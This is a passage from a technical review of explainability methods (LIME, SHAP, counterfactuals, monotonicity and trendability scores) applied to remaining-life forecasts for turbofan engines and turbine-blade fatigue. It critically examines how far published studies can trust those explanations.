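| Sensor 11, static pressure at the compressor outlet | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Sensor 3, temperature at the compressor outlet | 1.0 | 6.4 |

FD004 contains both fan and compressor faults, so an engineer might take the raw model's ranking as a sign of fan trouble and the rescaled model's as a sign of compressor trouble. The contributions varied little across ten training runs with different random seeds, so repeating the training would not have revealed the problem. Adeel warns against treating such a ranking as physical knowledge.

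### Comparing a learned model with an expert formula

The bushing study had no fixed statement of engineers' knowledge against which to check a ranking, but a study of turbine-blade material had a formula. In *Can Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Help*, Glaser, Seifert and Oelke (2024) examined thermomechanical fatigue, the damage that builds up as a part heats, cools and carries load each time a turbine starts and stops. They wanted to know whether a model trained on test results had learned something that the experts' formula lacked.

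The formula estimates the number of cycles to failure as

$$N_f = \frac{A}{D_{TMF}^{\,B}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants, and the damage parameter $D_{TMF}$ combines the stress and strain in each cycle with the material's elastic, plastic and creep properties. Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Engineers can calibrate the formula for a new material with about 25 tests.

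The researchers collected 302 tests of the nickel alloy MAR-M247 from 12 published sources. The temperature stayed constant in 185 of them and varied with the load in 117. Lifetimes ranged from 17 to 1,820,000 cycles, so the team measured errors on a logarithmic scale. The formula had an error of 0.496, so it was typically wrong by a factor of about 3.1. A random forest had an error of 0.292 when its inputs included the experts' quantities and 0.297 with simple ones such as strain, stress and temperature, a factor of about 2 in both cases.

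The comparison was uneven, because the formula's material properties came from 22 tests, whereas the forest trained on about 240 in each of five rounds. The "simple" inputs were also more complex than they look, because the stresses and strains came from an engineering model of how the alloy deforms.

The team then computed permutation importance. With simple inputs, the forest relied most on the plastic strain range, the permanent part of the stretching in each cycle. This agrees with the Coffin–Manson model, which predicts life from that quantity. Support vector regression was almost as accurate but relied most on maximum temperature, and plastic strain range ranked fourth. When the team added the experts' quantities, $D_{TMF}$ ranked first in the forest by a wide margin.

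Some of this agrees with fatigue theory, and *Exploration of materials fatigue influence factors using interpretable machine learning* (2024) likewise found that SHAP results matched known physics despite correlated inputs. Such agreement is reassuring, but it comes from cases where engineers already knew the answer. Three details in the Offenburg study show how a ranking can mislead where they don't:

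- The plot for the forest suggests that $D_{TMF}$ alone is almost enough. When the team trained a forest on $D_{TMF}$ alone, it performed poorly.
- Minimum stress ranked high even alongside $D_{TMF}$, which seemed to hint at something missing from the formula. But in an earlier abstract, Glaser and colleagues reported that leaving it out did not worsen the forecasts, so other inputs apparently carried the same information.
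- Hold time, the period a part spends at maximum load, had almost no importance. Engineers know that long holds at high temperature shorten life through creep. Only about 5% of the tests contained holds that affected the result, so the models had little chance to learn this.

An engineer who followed the ranking instead of the physics would have dropped hold time from the formula, which would then have overestimated the life of blades that run hot for long periods. The expert formula already includes creep, so it needs as few as two tests with different hold times to calibrate the effect of hold time.

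The researchers concluded that the main trends supported the formula, but that the explanations gave no direct hint of how to change it. They suspected some of its simplifications, such as the way it derives an effective stress range from the ratio of minimum to maximum stress. As a next step, they proposed a boosting model that starts from the expert formula and adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The trees would then learn only corrections to the formula, and ranking their inputs would show which ones the corrections depend on most. Because the 302 tests came from 12 sources, some of the correction might reflect differences between laboratories, which the team could check by holding back one source at a time.

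## Local explanations of a single forecast

A global ranking can't tell a technician why the model gives one engine 32 more cycles when a typical engine gets 80. A small invented model shows how the main methods work out an answer, and why their answers differ. Let $a$ be an engine's temperature and $b$ its vibration, each in standard deviations above the fleet average, and suppose the model has learned the formula

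$$f(a,b) = 80 - 15a - 10b - 4ab$$

The last term makes heat shorten the forecast more in an engine that also vibrates. For an engine with $a=2$ and $b=1$, the forecast is $80-30-10-8=32$ cycles. A real network has no such short formula, but the methods below apply to both the formula and the network because they require little more than running the model on chosen readings.

### LIME: a straight line near one engine

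LIME approximates the model, close to one engine's readings, with a linear formula that an engineer can read. It has four steps:

1. Copy the engine's window of readings a few thousand times, changing the values at random in each copy.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its forecasts.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original window.
4. Fit a linear regression to the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

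Formally, LIME picks the linear formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\left[f(x')-g(x')\right]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(x') = e^{-D(x,x')^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $x$ is the original window, $x'$ a copy, $D$ the distance between them, and $\Omega$ a penalty that keeps the number of inputs in $g$ small. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Baptista, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, follow the LIME software's recommendation of $\sigma = \tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ inputs. (Their printed kernel lacks the minus sign, without which the most distant copies would count most.)

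The user chooses LIME's kernel width, and that choice changes the explanation. Suppose LIME draws its copies of the example engine from the whole fleet, with temperature and vibration varying independently around the fleet average. The coefficients below are in cycles per standard deviation.

| Kernel width | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | −19 | −18 |
| Recommended, $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{2}$ | −17.6 | −15.1 |
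| Very wide | −15 | −10 |

Although the model and the engine are the same in every row, a technician would conclude from a narrow kernel that heat and vibration matter almost equally, and from a wide one that heat matters 1.5 times as much as vibration.

LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they don't add up to the forecast. Multiplying the narrow-kernel slopes by the engine's readings gives −38 and −18, a total of −56, although the forecast is only 48 cycles below the average engine's. As *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out, the lack of a fixed total makes it hard to check whether a LIME explanation is complete.

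Analysts can also sort each sensor's values into bins, such as quarters of the fleet, so that the explanation refers to a range ("temperature in the hottest quarter") instead of a slope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) justifies this by noting that, without bins, LIME gives a purely linear model the same coefficients for every case. Those coefficients are accurate but give no information specific to the individual case.

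If LIME adds independent noise of one standard deviation to each of a sensor window's 420 readings, nearly every copy ends up about equally far from the original. At the recommended kernel width, two-thirds of the copies have weights between 0.15 and 0.19, so the weighting has almost no effect and the "local" explanation covers a very broad neighbourhood. Temperatures in the copies also jump up and down from one flight to the next, as no engine's would. Shifting each sensor's whole 30-cycle record up or down by a single amount leaves only 14 values to vary, one per sensor. The copies then stay smooth, and the weights of the middle two-thirds range more usefully, from 0.09 to 0.33.

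Finally, the copies are random, so a second run gives somewhat different coefficients. *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) explains forecasts of airline passenger numbers, and its explanations were stable for widths from $0.5\sqrt{p}$ to $1.0\sqrt{p}$. Its linear formulas typically reproduced 86% of the variation in the model's forecasts for the copies (median $R^2$ of 0.86). Results on engine data have been much worse.

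### LIME on engine data

Baptista and colleagues applied LIME to gated recurrent units, neural networks that read sensor data cycle by cycle and retain information from earlier cycles. They used FD001, with 14 sensors and time as inputs, and examined three trained networks to compare the explanations. They also explained the forecasts for one engine at cycles 10, 90 and 180 of its life.

| Network | Typical forecast error (cycles) | Average $R^2$ of LIME | $R^2$ at cycle 10 | $R^2$ at cycle 90 | $R^2$ at cycle 180 |
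|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 14.0% | 48.2% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 46.7 | 14.1% | 24.0% | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 46.0 | 28.1% | 60.5% | 10.2% | 22.8% |

On average, LIME's formula failed to explain more than 70% of the variation in each network's output near the point it was meant to explain. It was worst at cycle 90, in the middle of the engine's life, when a forecast would be most useful for planning. The researchers say that the result raises concerns, and they recommend checking $R^2$ before trusting any single explanation. This is good advice and easy to follow, because LIME's regression already produces $R^2$. A low $R^2$ can mean either that the network is strongly curved or that the neighbourhood is too wide, and repeating the analysis with several narrower kernels would help to separate the two.

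A high $R^2$ also doesn't mean the forecast is good, because $R^2$ compares LIME's line with the network's predictions, not with the engine's actual remaining life. At cycle 10, network 1 predicted the engine's remaining life exactly and network 3 had the largest error of the three, yet LIME fitted network 3 best.

The study's most encouraging observation is that the factors pointing to failure grew in number and size as the engine neared the end of its life. But I would expect this pattern from almost any explanation of a falling forecast, because the explanation has to attribute the fall to something. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that LIME identified the right sensors.

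In *Explainable and Interpretable AI-Assisted Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aeroengines*, Protopapadakis, Apostolidis and Kalfas trained a deep network on simulated turbofan data with a reading for every second of each flight. LIME explained the network's predictions well on simple datasets, but its explanations became less satisfactory as the data became more complex. The network's accuracy fell at the same time, so LIME may have described a good model badly, or it may have correctly described a model that had learned less of the physics.

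### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

In the 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In prognostics, the same method divides the difference between one engine's forecast and a reference engine's forecast among the sensors. The calculation starts with the reference engine's readings and replaces them with the first engine's, one sensor at a time, measuring how much each swap changes the forecast. Because the order of the swaps can affect these changes, each sensor's share is its average change over all possible orders.

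For the example engine and an average reference engine ($a=0$, $b=0$, forecast 80), there are two orders:

| Order of the swaps | Temperature's effect | Vibration's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then vibration | 80 → 50, or −30 | 50 → 32, or −18 |
| Vibration, then temperature | 70 → 32, or −38 | 80 → 70, or −10 |
| Average | −34 | −14 |

The contributions add up to −48, exactly the difference between 32 and 80. In general, for $p$ sensors forming the set $N$, the contribution of sensor $j$ is

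$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the forecast when the sensors in $S$ have this engine's readings and the rest have the reference readings. The fraction is the share of sensor orderings in which exactly the sensors in $S$ come before $j$.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. Approximation is usually necessary because the number of subsets to evaluate doubles with each added input. Evaluating the 16,384 subsets of 14 sensors is feasible, but 420 separate readings have $2^{420}$ subsets. Tree-based models are an exception because TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid listing the subsets.

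*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2023) lists two properties of Shapley values besides adding up correctly. Missingness means that a missing input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a sensor has at least as much effect as before, whatever the other sensors are doing, that sensor's contribution does not fall. No other way of dividing up the difference has all three properties.

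The same paper also warns that SHAP cannot capture interactions between sensors. In the example, the interaction term $-4ab$ takes 8 cycles off this engine's forecast. Neither sensor causes that loss alone, so the Shapley calculation gives each of them half. The two values therefore include the whole loss, but a technician who sees only −34 and −14 can't tell that part of each number depends on the other sensor.

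The paper's more serious warning is that when sensors are correlated, the swaps create readings that no engine could produce, as shuffling does in permutation importance.

*An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) applies LIME and SHAP to the same C-MAPSS forecast, which gave 148.35 remaining cycles for an engine that had 151 left. In both explanations, sensor 11, a pressure at the compressor outlet, played a large role in raising the forecast. In LIME's explanation, sensor 1, the fan inlet temperature, also lowered it. Judging by the number of rows, the data appear to be FD001, where sensor 1 never changes. A constant reading can't distinguish a worn engine from a new one, so an engineer should remove it from the explanation.

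Agreement between LIME and SHAP offers only some reassurance, because both methods run the same model on altered readings, and the same impossible combinations of readings can mislead both. The customer-churn study treats this agreement as a reason for confidence, but establishing faithfulness takes separate tests, such as those in which Nguyen and colleagues delete readings or add a little sensor noise.

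### Compared with which engine?

Every Shapley explanation depends on the reference. Here is the example engine again, with three different ones:

| Reference | Its forecast | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average engine ($a=0$, $b=0$) | 80 | −34 | −14 |
| Equally hot engine ($a=2$, $b=0$) | 50 | 0 | −18 |
| Same engine at its last inspection ($a=1.5$, $b=0$) | 57.5 | −8.5 | −17 |

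All three rows are correct. Compared with the average engine, this engine has a short forecast mainly because of heat. Compared with an equally hot engine, the difference is due entirely to vibration. An airline that flies only hot desert routes would learn little from the top row, since all its engines run hot, and a technician there should probably start with the vibration. The bottom row is useful to someone who wants to know what has changed since the last visit. The right comparison depends on what the operator is deciding, so choosing it is an engineering decision that can't be settled by calculation. In practice, people often use the software's default.

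The base value is usually an average over the training data, such as the model's average output on the training set, which Khan and colleagues use. In remaining-life work, this average mixes healthy and worn engines. The capped labels of engine 2 of FD001, for example, average about 94. If that were the base value, the contributions for an engine with a forecast of 94 would sum to zero, even though its forecast had already dropped 31 cycles below the healthy plateau. With a healthy engine as the reference, SHAP would divide those 31 cycles among the sensors, which is what a technician wants to see. The average also changes whenever a developer changes the cap.

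Flight conditions cause a related problem. Alomari, Baptista and Andó (2024), in *Integrating Network Theory and SHAP Analysis for Enhanced RUL Prediction in Aeronautics*, explained forecasts on N-CMAPSS, whose simulated engines fly under conditions recorded from real flights. For one engine, the leading inputs were core speed, a pressure labelled P50 and the temperature at the fan inlet. For another, they were core speed, the temperature at the turbine outlet and the pressure at the fan inlet. Temperature and pressure at the fan inlet mostly depend on altitude, speed and weather, so their contributions don't indicate damage there. A reference made up of flights at a similar altitude and speed would probably shrink those contributions. The forecasts for these two engines were also the least accurate of the 17 that the study tabulates, with errors of 14 and 17 cycles.

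Another way to deal with this is to rescale readings within each operating condition, as Adeel did, although he did not vary the SHAP reference. On FD002, the average contribution of the cycle counter fell from 21.2 to 9.2 cycles, while that of sensor 11 rose from 6.3 to 12.5. For the reader, rescaling is much like changing the reference, because a sensor value now counts as high only if it is high for its altitude. But he also changed the model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the shift a better reference alone would have produced.

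### What would have changed the forecast

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in an engine's readings that would have produced a different forecast. If $x$ is the engine's readings and $y$ the desired forecast, the analyst searches for altered readings $c$ that minimise

$$\text{loss}\left(f(c),\,y\right) + |x - c|$$

so that the forecast gets close to $y$ while the readings stay close to $x$. For the example engine to get 42 cycles instead of 32, its temperature could drop from 2 to 1.47, or its vibration from 1 to 0.44, or both could fall by 0.28. Which of these is smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance. In a straight line, moving both readings is shortest, but if the analyst adds up the separate changes, lowering the temperature alone is slightly shorter.

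Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, tried this on FD001 with a Bayesian recurrent network. Each weight in the network is a probability distribution, so every forecast has a spread as well as an average. They used DiCE, a program that looks for several varied counterfactuals at once, to search for readings that would raise or lower the average forecast by 10 cycles. DiCE can't handle time series, so they flattened each 30 × 14 window into a row of 420 numbers and made sure that a change at one cycle carried through to the later ones.

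They scored the variety of the results at 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also plotted the counterfactuals around each sensor's real record, with green points for a longer forecast and red for a shorter one. Near the end of an engine's life, the spread around the counterfactual forecasts narrowed. The researchers take this as a reason to trust maintenance based on the counterfactuals at that stage. The narrowing shows that the network's output is less uncertain, but it doesn't show whether a repair would have the predicted effect, and C-MAPSS engines never get repaired.

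In their example, an engine runs hot because of poor lubrication. A counterfactual may suggest lowering the temperature, but the high temperature is only a symptom, and the engine needs oil. Cooling the temperature sensor would lengthen the predicted life just as well. They conclude that an expert has to check the counterfactuals. Some suggestions pass this check. For example, they mention that washing an engine with water can lower its temperature and prolong its life.

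The study also used counterfactuals as extra training data to improve the model. Adding altered readings for which the forecast was less uncertain and retraining cut the typical error from 9.56 cycles to 8.47. Adding counterfactuals with shorter forecasts instead gave 9.01, those with longer forecasts 9.60, and both together 10.26, which was worse than adding none. These results are useful evidence about generating training data, but I don't think they show whether the counterfactuals are good explanations, since no technician saw them.

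One way to avoid impractical advice is to let the search alter only what an operator controls. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, divide the inputs into editable and fixed ones and penalise changes that would take a machine outside the range of the training data. Their model estimates the probability that a machine survives each future period, which lets it learn from machines that had not failed when recording stopped. They then looked for changes that would lengthen the predicted life by at least 10%:

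| Data | Target reached | Changes judged realistic |
|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS (FD001) | 53% | 20% |
| N-CMAPSS | 92% | 77% |
| Scania trucks | 27% | 95% |

The reported spreads imply that the first two rows rest on only about 15 and 13 engines, so the percentages are rough. The trucks are the most realistic test, but the method usually failed to find an answer for them. When it succeeded, the answer could be specific. For one truck, changing three of eight activity counters raised the predicted life from 77 to 97 time steps. An operator might use such a result to plan lighter work for the truck, but the link between the counters and remaining life is still a correlation. If trucks with low counts on those three counters also drive on better roads, lighter work on the same roads might not help.

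### Averaging local explanations into a ranking

Shapley values belong to single forecasts, but analysts routinely turn them into a global ranking by averaging their absolute sizes over $n$ forecasts:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j(i)\right|$$

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it also removes their direction. A bigger problem is that the average understates sensors that are decisive in only a few machines. If a sensor changes the forecast by 40 cycles in the 10% of machines with a particular fault and has no effect in the others, its average is 4 cycles. It therefore ranks below a sensor that changes the forecast by 6 cycles in every machine, even though the first sensor has the larger effect in machines with that fault.

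The ranking depends on the formula used to summarize the contributions. Their root mean square is 12.6 for the rare sensor and 6 for the steady one, which reverses the order. A beeswarm plot does not require such a formula because it draws one dot per forecast for each sensor. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), which covers the same Scania truck component, describes how the plot shows the direction and size of each effect and its link to the sensor's value. The rare sensor would appear as a cluster at zero with a small, distant group of dots, and an engineer would probably ask what the machines in that group had in common.

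An average Shapley value also depends on which forecasts it includes. More than half of engine 2's training windows come from the healthy plateau, so a ranking over all windows largely describes how the model recognises a healthy engine. The average also measures something different from permutation importance. A sensor that pushes forecasts in the wrong direction has a large average Shapley value, but shuffling it would improve the forecasts.

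When several inputs come from one physical sensor, as in Adeel's model, the order of the arithmetic also affects how much importance the sensor gets. Suppose the current value adds 6 cycles to a forecast and the recent average subtracts 5. Adeel adds the signed contributions and then takes the absolute value, which gives the sensor 1 cycle. Taking absolute values first would give it 11, even though the sensor barely affected the forecast.

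The alternative is to combine the sensors before training. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, the researchers grouped the FD004 sensors into seven clusters of correlated readings, replaced each cluster with a single weighted mixture, and trained a small recurrent network on the seven mixtures. The network's typical error, averaged over 30 runs, was 16.1 cycles. The mixture of temperatures, compressor pressure and bleed-air energy had the largest average SHAP value. The readings enter this mixture with negative weights, so a high value means a cool engine, and high values lengthened the forecast. The researchers write in one passage that higher temperatures increase the remaining life, but their formula supports their conclusions, where they write that higher temperatures raise the chance of failure.

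LIME weights are harder to average because their scale depends on the kernel, so Baptista and colleagues instead counted how often each input appeared among the ten largest weights. For the three networks, the physical and corrected core speeds appeared most often. A separate tree-based model relied most on time, the static pressure at the compressor outlet and the turbine outlet temperature. The fuel-flow ratio was also important in that model, though LIME almost ignored it. Baptista and colleagues suggest that different models may arrive at their predictions differently, which is possible. But I would not read much into the disagreement, because a count treats the tenth-largest weight the same as the largest, and these weights came from formulas that reproduced only 14% to 28% of the networks' behaviour.

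### A map of interactions

A ranking of sensors doesn't show which pairs interact. SHAP interaction values separate each pair's joint effect from the sensors' individual effects. Compared with the average engine, the example engine's predicted remaining life is 30 cycles shorter because of temperature alone, 10 cycles shorter because of vibration alone, and a further 8 cycles shorter because of their interaction.

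Alomari and colleagues drew such values as a network. Each circle is an input, sized in proportion to its average absolute SHAP value, and a thicker line between two circles means a stronger interaction. An algorithm colours groups of closely linked inputs. Core speed and turbine outlet temperature had one of the strongest links, and the flight's Mach number interacted with both. The researchers interpret these links in engineering terms, for example as a sign that speed adjustments help to control the engine's heat.

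The method does not fully support that reading. They computed the interactions on a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates their neural network, so the map is two models removed from the engine and depends on how well the surrogate matches the network. The lines also have no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether an interaction is strong or only slightly stronger than other weak ones.

Interaction is a property of the model and correlation is a property of the data, and an engineer would investigate them differently. They are easy to confuse, especially because the study includes a second network, built by a different technique, whose lines show which sensors move together once the others are taken into account. A model that forecasts $80-10T-10P$ has no interaction between temperature and pressure, even if the two readings are identical on every engine. In the model $80-15a-10b-4ab$, heat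 and vibration interact even if they are unrelated across the fleet.

### Explanations for a group of machines

Explanations can also be averaged over engines that share a fault or a stage of life, a useful level between one engine and the whole fleet. The sensor worth 40 cycles in a tenth of the machines would come first, with 40, in a separate ranking for those machines, and would have a value of zero in the ranking for the rest. Both numbers are easy to interpret. *Degradation mode identification and remaining useful life prediction*, by Rezazadeh, Lamanna and colleagues, combines the two tasks in one framework, and the modes it identifies could define the groups.

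The value of comparing explanations across groups of engines depends on how the analyst forms the groups. The C-MAPSS files do not label each engine's fault, so on FD003 and FD004 an analyst has to infer which engines have a failing fan. If they cluster engines by their SHAP values, the clusters will differ in sensor use by construction, so the differences are not evidence that the model distinguishes the faults. Clusters based on the raw sensor records are somewhat better, although the model learned from the same records. The most convincing groups would come from outside the data, such as a workshop's notes on which component the crew found damaged when they opened the engine. If a model trained without those notes relied on different sensors for fan and compressor cases, that would be real evidence that it had learned to tell the faults apart.

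Operators must use forecasts to group running engines by stage of life, because the true remaining life is unknown. A worn engine that is wrongly forecast as healthy will therefore be grouped with the healthy ones. For a past fleet that ran to failure, the analyst can group engines by true remaining life instead, and can separately examine those the model placed in the wrong stage.

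## Checking explanations against known sensor behaviour

Engineers had to choose which sensors to use in forecasts long before anyone tried to explain a neural network, and they developed scores for this that need only run-to-failure records. Two research groups have since compared these scores with SHAP explanations, expecting a good model to rely on the sensors an engineer would have picked. The scores don't account for whether wear should raise or lower a sensor's reading, which is a basic fact about the sensor.

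### Three scores for choosing sensors

Coble and Hines's forecasting method fits a curve to a single quantity that tracks wear and extends the curve until it reaches a failure threshold. This works best if the quantity keeps moving in one direction (monotonicity), follows the same shape on every machine (trendability) and has about the same value at failure (prognosability). Their paper *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data* gives formulas for scoring these three properties.

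Monotonicity measures how consistently a sensor moves in one direction. For $M$ engines, where engine $i$ has $N_i$ recorded cycles, it is

$$\text{Monotonicity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\left|\text{rises}_i - \text{falls}_i\right|}{N_i - 1}$$

where the rises and falls are changes from one cycle to the next. A temperature that rises on 80 of 100 steps and falls on 20 scores 0.6. Coble and Hines reason that mechanical parts don't repair themselves, so a wear signal should not reverse. They make an exception for batteries, which can recover a little when idle. The score is now a standard tool, and MathWorks includes it in its MATLAB software as a function that can rank candidate sensors in a bar chart.

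Noise can make this score low even when a sensor has a clear trend. Suppose a sensor drifts upwards over 200 cycles by four times the standard deviation of its noise, which is obvious on a plot. The drift is only 0.02 standard deviations per cycle, so the reading rises on about 50.6% of the steps and the sensor scores about 0.03. A sensor with no drift scores about the same, because its rises and falls rarely balance exactly. Coble and Hines therefore advise smoothing the data first, so the score depends partly on how the analyst smooths the data.

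Prognosability measures how tightly the readings cluster at failure, relative to how far they moved during the engine's life:

$$\text{Prognosability} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{std}_i\left[x_i(N_i)\right]}{\text{mean}_i\left|x_i(1)-x_i(N_i)\right|}\right)$$

If a reading typically moves by 10 units and its final values have a standard deviation of 1, the score is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90. If half the engines end 10 units above their starting point and half end 10 units below, the standard deviation is also 10 and the score falls to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

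Trendability is supposed to measure whether the sensor follows the same course on every engine, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Baptista and colleagues take every pair of engines, stretch the shorter record to the length of the longer one, and use the weakest correlation they find:

$$\text{Trendability} = \min_{i,k}\left|\text{corr}(x_i, x_k)\right|$$

A recent study of FD002 from Istanbul Medeniyet University instead correlates each engine's readings with time and averages the results:

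$$\text{Trendability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\text{corr}(x_i, t_i)\right|$$

Baptista and colleagues credit Coble and Hines for their definitions, but the formula in the original paper is different again. For each engine, Coble and Hines add the fraction of steps on which the reading rises to the fraction on which its slope increases. Trendability is then 1 minus the standard deviation of that sum across engines. They describe it as a working version that is particularly sensitive to noise. The three formulas can give very different answers for the same noise-free sensor:

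| Behaviour of the sensor | Coble and Hines | Baptista and colleagues | FD002 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line on every engine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls, then rises by the same amount, on every engine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises in a straight line on half the engines, falls on the other half | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The sensor in the last row would worry an engineer most, because the same reading could come from a healthy engine or a worn one, yet two of the formulas give it the maximum score. A sensor that falls on every engine also scores as high as one that rises on every engine under all three formulas, so none of them can show that a model has learned the wrong direction.

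### Scoring the attributions instead of the sensors

Baptista and colleagues applied the same formulas to SHAP values. Each sensor has a SHAP value at every cycle of an engine's life, so these values form a curve, just as the readings do. The researchers tested six hypotheses on FD001. Three were that the SHAP curves tend to be monotonic, trendable and prognosable. The other three were that sensors with higher scores on each measure tend to have SHAP curves with higher scores on it.

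They used a linear regression, a perceptron (a simple neural network) and an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output connections. They trained each model on a random 40% of the engines, tested it on another 40%, and repeated the process ten times. Before training, they cleaned the sensor records with a denoising network trained on pairs of synthetic signals, one noisy and one clean.

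Most sensors then scored well on FD001, but the two core speeds did not:

| Sensor | Monotonicity | Trendability | Prognosability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, turbine outlet temperature | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 11, static pressure at the compressor outlet | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 12, fuel-flow ratio | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 15, bypass ratio | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 9, core speed | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
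| 14, corrected core speed | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The prognosability of the two core speeds is close to 0.37, the value for a sensor that ends high on half the engines and low on the other half, so they are poor candidates for extending a curve to a threshold. Yet when Baptista later applied LIME to recurrent networks on C-MAPSS data, these two speeds appeared most often among the largest weights. LIME's explanations matched those networks poorly, so this may mean little. The networks may also have used the core speeds in combination with other readings, which prognosability does not measure because it scores one sensor at a time.

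The first three hypotheses were hard to reject because the researchers said in advance that they would accept them even if some sensors behaved differently, and they set no numerical threshold for rejection. Of the 42 SHAP curves assessed on each measure across the three models, only four scored below 0.5 for monotonicity, but about a third did for trendability.

For the other three hypotheses, the researchers ranked the 14 sensors twice, once by each sensor's own score and once by the score of its SHAP curve, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. They treated a correlation of 0.5 as moderate.

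| Model | Monotonicity | Trendability | Prognosability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Perceptron | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Echo state network | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

They accepted all three hypotheses. With only 14 sensors, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so the perceptron's 0.52 for trendability is borderline. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise from training, but not the uncertainty from having so few sensors.

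### Why the linear model had to agree

The strongest results in the table come from the linear model, and they follow from arithmetic. A linear model forecasts

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

With the average engine as the reference, swapping in one sensor's reading changes the forecast by the same amount whatever the order of the swaps. The SHAP value of sensor $j$ at cycle $t$ is therefore

$$\phi_j(t) = w_j\left[x_j(t) - \bar{x}_j\right]$$

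where $\bar{x}_j$ is the sensor's average. The SHAP curve is the sensor's own curve, shifted by a constant and multiplied by a constant. As long as $w_j$ is not zero, neither change affects any of the three scores:

- For monotonicity, a positive weight preserves every rise and fall. A negative weight exchanges them, but the score uses the absolute difference.
- For trendability, a correlation doesn't change when an analyst shifts or rescales the curves, and the absolute value removes any change of sign.
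- For prognosability, the weight multiplies both the standard deviation of the final values and the average distance travelled, so it cancels.

The SHAP curve and the sensor must then have identical scores, and the rank correlation must be exactly 1, whatever the weights are. The explanations would score as well as the sensors even if the weights were random and the forecasts useless, or if a weight had the wrong sign, so that a hotter engine got a longer forecast.

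The reported figures fall a little short of 1, probably because the researchers estimated SHAP values by an approximate method. They mention that physical fan speed contributed zero to the linear model's predictions for most of the engine's life. Under the exact formula, a contribution is zero only if the weight is zero or the reading equals its average, so the approximation may have turned very small contributions into zeros.

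Only the two neural networks, then, could have given a surprising result. The model from the previous section, with forecast $80 - 15a - 10b - 4ab$ for temperature $a$ and vibration $b$, illustrates why they agree less. Against the average engine, the temperature's SHAP value is $-15a - 2ab$, so it depends partly on vibration. Suppose that over three cycles the temperature rises steadily and the vibration dips and recovers:

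| Cycle | Temperature | Vibration | SHAP value of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | −17.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | −16.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | −20.4 |

The temperature has a monotonicity of 1, but its SHAP curve rises once and falls once, giving a monotonicity of 0. The SHAP values are exactly right for this model. Correct attributions can therefore agree poorly with a sensor when sensors interact in the model. In the study, the perceptron had the least agreement and the lowest average error of the three models, although one comparison is weak evidence about whether the two are connected.

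### Smoothness and trust

Baptista and colleagues conclude from the monotonic, trendable and prognosable curves that "we can trust SHAP values". They argue that an attribution that fluctuated with no clear trend would indicate an unstable explanation. But the three-cycle example fluctuates for a good reason, and a smooth explanation can still be wrong. A program that ignored the model and reported each sensor's distance from its average as its "contribution" would match the sensors perfectly on this test.

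The denoising makes smooth curves even more likely, because smooth inputs to a reasonably smooth model give smooth attributions. A denoising network trained on synthetic wear signals may also tend to make any record resemble those signals. The study also assumes from the start that the software's estimates of the Shapley values are reasonably good, which is much of what someone would want to establish before trusting them.

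A faithful explanation can score low on monotonicity. A model that had perfectly learned the capped target for engine 2 of FD001 would predict 125 cycles until cycle 162 and then count down to zero at failure, at cycle 287. An attribution that followed this forecast would be flat for 161 steps and fall on the other 125. Its monotonicity would be 125/286, or 0.44, which is below the 0.5 threshold the researchers used to separate high scores from low ones.

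The scores are more useful for picking out attributions to investigate. Neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely, so a jump of 20 cycles overnight in a sensor's attribution needs explaining. The cause might be an interaction with another sensor, a faulty reading or random error in the SHAP estimate, and an engineer can look into each.

Baptista and colleagues also ask whether a simple model with SHAP might be enough to find the best sensors. For a linear model, scoring the SHAP curves gives the same ranking as scoring the sensors directly, which requires no training.

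### Comparing the scores with importance on FD002

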